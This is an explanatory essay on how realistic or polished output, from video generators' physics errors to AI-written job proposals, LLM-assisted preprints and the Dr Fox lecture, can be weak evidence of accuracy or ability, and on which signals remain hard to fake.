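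Video generators' pictures have also become more realistic, but tests that score both appearance and physics still find a gap between the two. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) gives Sora 2 and Veo 3 at least 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects, but less than 0.7 for physics. In *Principia* (2026), six leading generators all scored around 0.8 for visual quality, and none scored above 0.45 for physical consistency, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. *Principia* also found that in two model families the larger model did worse on at least one kind of physical event, so larger models aren't always better at physics.

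*RigidBench* (2026) compared eight video generators and found a correlation of −0.89 between how closely their frames resembled the reference video and how accurately objects moved. One possible reason is that a clip in which hardly anything moves will still match most of the background. Resemblance to a reference also differs from looking real to a viewer, so this result does not show that generators with more realistic output have worse physics.

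PhysLoop comes closer to separating realism from physical plausibility, because it compares results with and without the step in which Seedance redraws the simulated scene. Adding that step raised people's average rating for realism from 2.59 to 3.72, but raised their rating for physical plausibility only slightly. The complete system scored higher than Seedance alone on physical plausibility but looked less realistic.

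The gap has therefore probably narrowed for the best systems, but a clip's realism is still weak evidence that its motion is accurate. Physics-IQ may also exaggerate the remaining errors, because it compares each clip with one real outcome and penalises any other, even a physically possible one.

### A ball that falls too slowly

*Physion-Eval* (2026) found that untrained people could reliably spot many implausible events. In first-person clips, they did best when something broke or changed shape and worse with friction, heat and flowing liquids. *PhyProbe* (2026) cites research suggesting that people detect only conspicuous violations and overlook small ones. Viewers can also miss a large error in a quantity such as acceleration, because they don't measure it.

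Suppose a generated clip shows a ball dropping from a shelf 1.2 metres high. The ball falls straight down, speeds up, and bounces, and its shadow moves correctly. At 24 frames per second, it lands after 19 frames, or 0.79 seconds. An object that starts at rest falls a distance d = ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so g = 2d/t². Here that is 2.4 divided by 0.63, or about 3.8 metres per second squared, which is roughly the gravity of Mars. On Earth g is 9.8, and the ball would have landed after 12 frames, only three-tenths of a second earlier.

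The numbers in this example are invented, but the error is common. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found that most generators made objects fall at rates closer to those on the Moon or Mars than on Earth. A defender of the generator could reply that the clip is in slow motion, or that the shelf is really 3.1 metres high.

Adding a second ball makes it possible to test a clip without knowing its playback speed, its scale or the strength of gravity. Galileo's principle is that everything falls at the same rate when there is no air resistance. If two balls start falling together from 1.2 and 0.6 metres, the upper one must have fallen 0.6 metres when the lower one lands. If it has fallen only 0.4 metres, and both are equally far from the camera, the clip is wrong. Most of the generators that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested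 failed this test too. Extra training on only 100 examples largely corrected one of them, which suggests that the fault was easy to repair but does not show that the generator had learned any other law.

### Separate marks for text

Testers can also separate appearance from accuracy in text. They can ask readers how clear and expert an answer sounds, and have other people check its claims or run its code without considering the style. Physics-IQ suggests how to set a fair maximum score. Two competent lawyers will answer the same question somewhat differently, as two takes of the same domino scene differ, so a machine should not lose marks if its answer differs from one lawyer's by no more than the other lawyer's does.

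Video generators can produce sharp frames that form a physically impossible sequence. Language models have a similar failure, called Potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly but cannot use it. So a company that shows its new model writes better than the old one has not shown that the new model's answers are more often right.

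## Polished prose as a sign of good work

A well-written job application or research paper used to be decent evidence that its author could do the job or had done good research. Writing well took effort, though usually less for people who knew their subject. Language models now let anyone produce polished prose with little effort, so it is much weaker evidence about the person who sends it.

### Why writing well was informative

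In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how education could show employers who was able, even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier. The same reasoning applies to job application letters. Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $40. An able programmer quickly sees what the job involves and writes the letter in an hour, which she values at $20. A less able programmer needs three hours, which he values at $60. She writes the letter and he doesn't, so the employer learns something about an applicant's ability from receiving a tailored letter, even without checking what it says.

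Real applicants are harder to sort, because some able people are too busy to write and some less able people write beautifully. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and that 80% of them send a tailored letter, while 10% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 8, so a tailored letter raises the probability that its sender is able from 50% to 89%. Now suppose a language model reduces the effort of writing such a letter to almost nothing.

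| Invented situation | Able applicants who send a tailored letter | Other applicants who send one | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a sender is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes unaided | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Some applicants use a language model | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Nearly everyone uses one | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Less able applicants use one most | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |

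The ratio can fall below 1. If able applicants rely on their records and write a few plain lines, while weaker applicants send whatever the model produces, a polished letter is slight evidence that its sender is less able.

### Applications for freelance work

In their working paper *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short digital jobs. Each applicant names a price and sends a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing some 90 words. An applicant could avoid even that small effort by pasting in an old proposal.

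To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four concerned general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The five tailoring marks counted double, but they dropped to zero if the proposal was nearly identical to another from the same applicant. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

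| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5, or 11.9 with the website's own AI writing tool |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Clear English alone was worth little on this website even before ChatGPT, because employers paid for tailoring but not measurably for the general qualities. At that time, applicants who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, but among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted a five-star result about as well as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

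Employers kept paying something for high scores after the scores stopped predicting good work. They may have been slow to adjust, but the ratings are an imperfect guide because only workers who got the job were rated. Someone who won a job despite a poor proposal probably had other strengths, which would hide some of the proposal's value in both periods.

Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from it to estimate the effect on who gets hired. Employers in the model could then choose only by price and visible facts such as reputation and country. Workers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they won fewer jobs when employers paid more attention to price.

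These percentages come from a simulation, and nobody has observed such a change in the real market. The simulation assumes proposals have become worthless, whereas real employers still gave them some weight and could question applicants by message. It also deliberately leaves out other effects of language models, such as helping weaker programmers write better code. Small coding jobs on one website may be a poor guide to hiring elsewhere, especially where employers interview people.

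### Scientific manuscripts

Among scientific papers that show signs of AI help, complex writing now indicates weaker work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from three large archives covering the natural and social sciences.

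To detect the use of language models, Kusumegi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often words appeared in the original and rewritten versions, then flagged later abstracts whose vocabulary resembled that of the rewritten versions. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

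More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers flagged for such signs. This held in all three archives, and also for reviewers' scores of 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. Flagged papers were also more complex on average. After their first flagged paper, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar authors who showed no sign of using a language model. Editors therefore have more papers to sort and can no longer use complex writing as a quick sign of quality.

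The main weakness is in detecting which papers used a language model. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four other detectors and found that they flagged abstracts polished by ChatGPT hardly more often than the originals. One flagged 3 of 100 polished abstracts and 2 of the originals. Kusumegi and colleagues used a different method, but they accept that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the model writes. The flagged papers therefore probably overrepresent authors who pasted in text with little revision, and people who are careless with text may also be careless with data. The reversal may therefore apply only to careless use of language models.

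Complex writing is also not necessarily polished, since long words and sentences can make a paper worse. Publication is a crude measure of quality, particularly for preprints posted only months before the study ended. The models have changed a great deal since June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that using the models caused any of these differences.

They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak science. But the conference reviewers gave lower scores to flagged papers whose language was more complex, so it apparently did not mislead experts who read the whole paper, though it is more likely to mislead an editor who skims an abstract.

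Judging papers by their prose was also unfair to good scientists who wrote poor English. Output rose most, by 43% to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. If weak English had held these authors back, judging their papers by the prose often misled readers, who lose little by no longer doing so.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Readers without expert knowledge have more trouble ignoring the surface features of a text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects trust in an answer. They showed 179 people a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, correctly answered roughly 50–63% of the questions selected.

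Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one, or just a statement of how sure the model was. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and the bare statements about nine. Length could not affect accuracy, because the model had already chosen its answer, but people were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare statements, where guessing would give 50%. In a companion experiment with ordinary explanations, people scored about 59–60% on this measure, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 75–78%. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were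 doubtful that their prose did not convey.

The wording of an answer can help readers judge whether it is right, if that wording is tied to accuracy. People were less confident in answers that included "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

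Most participants knew little about the subjects, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. A doctor reading a long medical explanation might find a mistake that a nine-word answer would have hidden. The models are also old, and newer ones may express doubt more accurately.

### The Dr Fox lecture

A speaker's manner can impress even a highly educated audience. In 1970 a group of American university teachers on a training course heard a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The speaker was an actor who knew nothing about the subject, but the organisers introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

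Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published the experiment in 1973. *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of the research that followed, describes how they prepared the talk. They took a popular article on game theory and filled it with ambiguities, invented terms, false inferences and contradictions. The actor added lively gestures, jokes and references to irrelevant subjects. He spoke for an hour and answered questions for another half hour. The audience's ratings were uniformly positive, as were those of two further groups who watched a film of the lecture. None of the 55 people in the three groups realised that the lecture was nonsense.

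Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly concluded that the lecture had seduced its audience into thinking they had learned something. But their study had no test of learning and no meaningful lecture for comparison. In 1975 Ware and Reed Williams ran a study that had both. The same actor recorded six lectures on one medical topic. The lectures covered many, some or few of the relevant points, with a lively and a flat version at each level of coverage. According to an abstract reproduced by Discover, 207 students rated the lectures and took a 26-question test.

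Students rated flatly delivered lectures higher when they had more content. They rated lively lectures equally well regardless of how much content they had, although they learned less when there was less content. Lively delivery also raised test scores, so students were not entirely wrong to reward it.

Later studies found that the effect depends on the audience's reasons for listening and on what the questionnaire asks. In 1979 Perry, Abrami and Leventhal used a real professor, gave students reading material, and promised some of them extra credit for a good test result. Delivery outweighed content in the ratings of only one of the four groups. In 1982 Marsh and Ware reanalysed the earlier experiments, looking at each type of rating question separately. Lively delivery mainly raised ratings for enthusiasm, while more content raised ratings for knowledge. Among students promised money for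 correct test answers, only content mattered.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and again got favourable ratings. They also asked the students whether they had learned anything, and most said no. Peer and Babad therefore rejected the idea that the students had been seduced, though Strømsø points out that about 30% believed they had learned something. Students who already knew some game theory recognised that the content was meaningless but still found Dr Fox engaging. A company that asks users only whether they liked a chatbot's answer could make the same mistake as the 1973 researchers, because people can like an answer without believing it.

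### Signs that are still hard to fake

Polished prose is evidence of ability only if it is harder to produce for people who lack that ability. Being difficult for everyone is not enough. Similarly, if Freelancer.com charged everyone $50 to apply, the fee would put off able and less able applicants alike, provided they expected to gain the same amount from applying.

A good reputation meets this condition, because a worker has to complete jobs well to earn one. According to Galdin and Silbert, a reputation one standard deviation better was worth as much to an applicant as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut by 2024. In both periods, hired workers with better reputations were more likely to finish with five stars. But visible facts about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. Newcomers also have no reputation, and by 2024 most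 applicants had never won a job on the website. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar problem in science if editors rely more on authors' institutions, because that would hurt the outsiders whom language models have helped.

Questioning people about their work is fairer to newcomers. A scientist who ran an experiment can explain why she discarded one measurement and kept another, whereas someone who has only a polished manuscript would have to invent a reason and keep it consistent under further questions. The questioning takes an expert's time and has to happen in person, because a candidate could otherwise read out a language model's answers. Employers can also run a short paid trial, but if the worker is allowed to use AI, the trial shows what the two can do together.

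Readers can also ask for evidence that is hard to produce unless the work is sound, such as a program that passes tests its author has not seen, or a result that another laboratory can reproduce. Published data and code are weaker evidence, because a language model can help fabricate both, but other researchers can check them.
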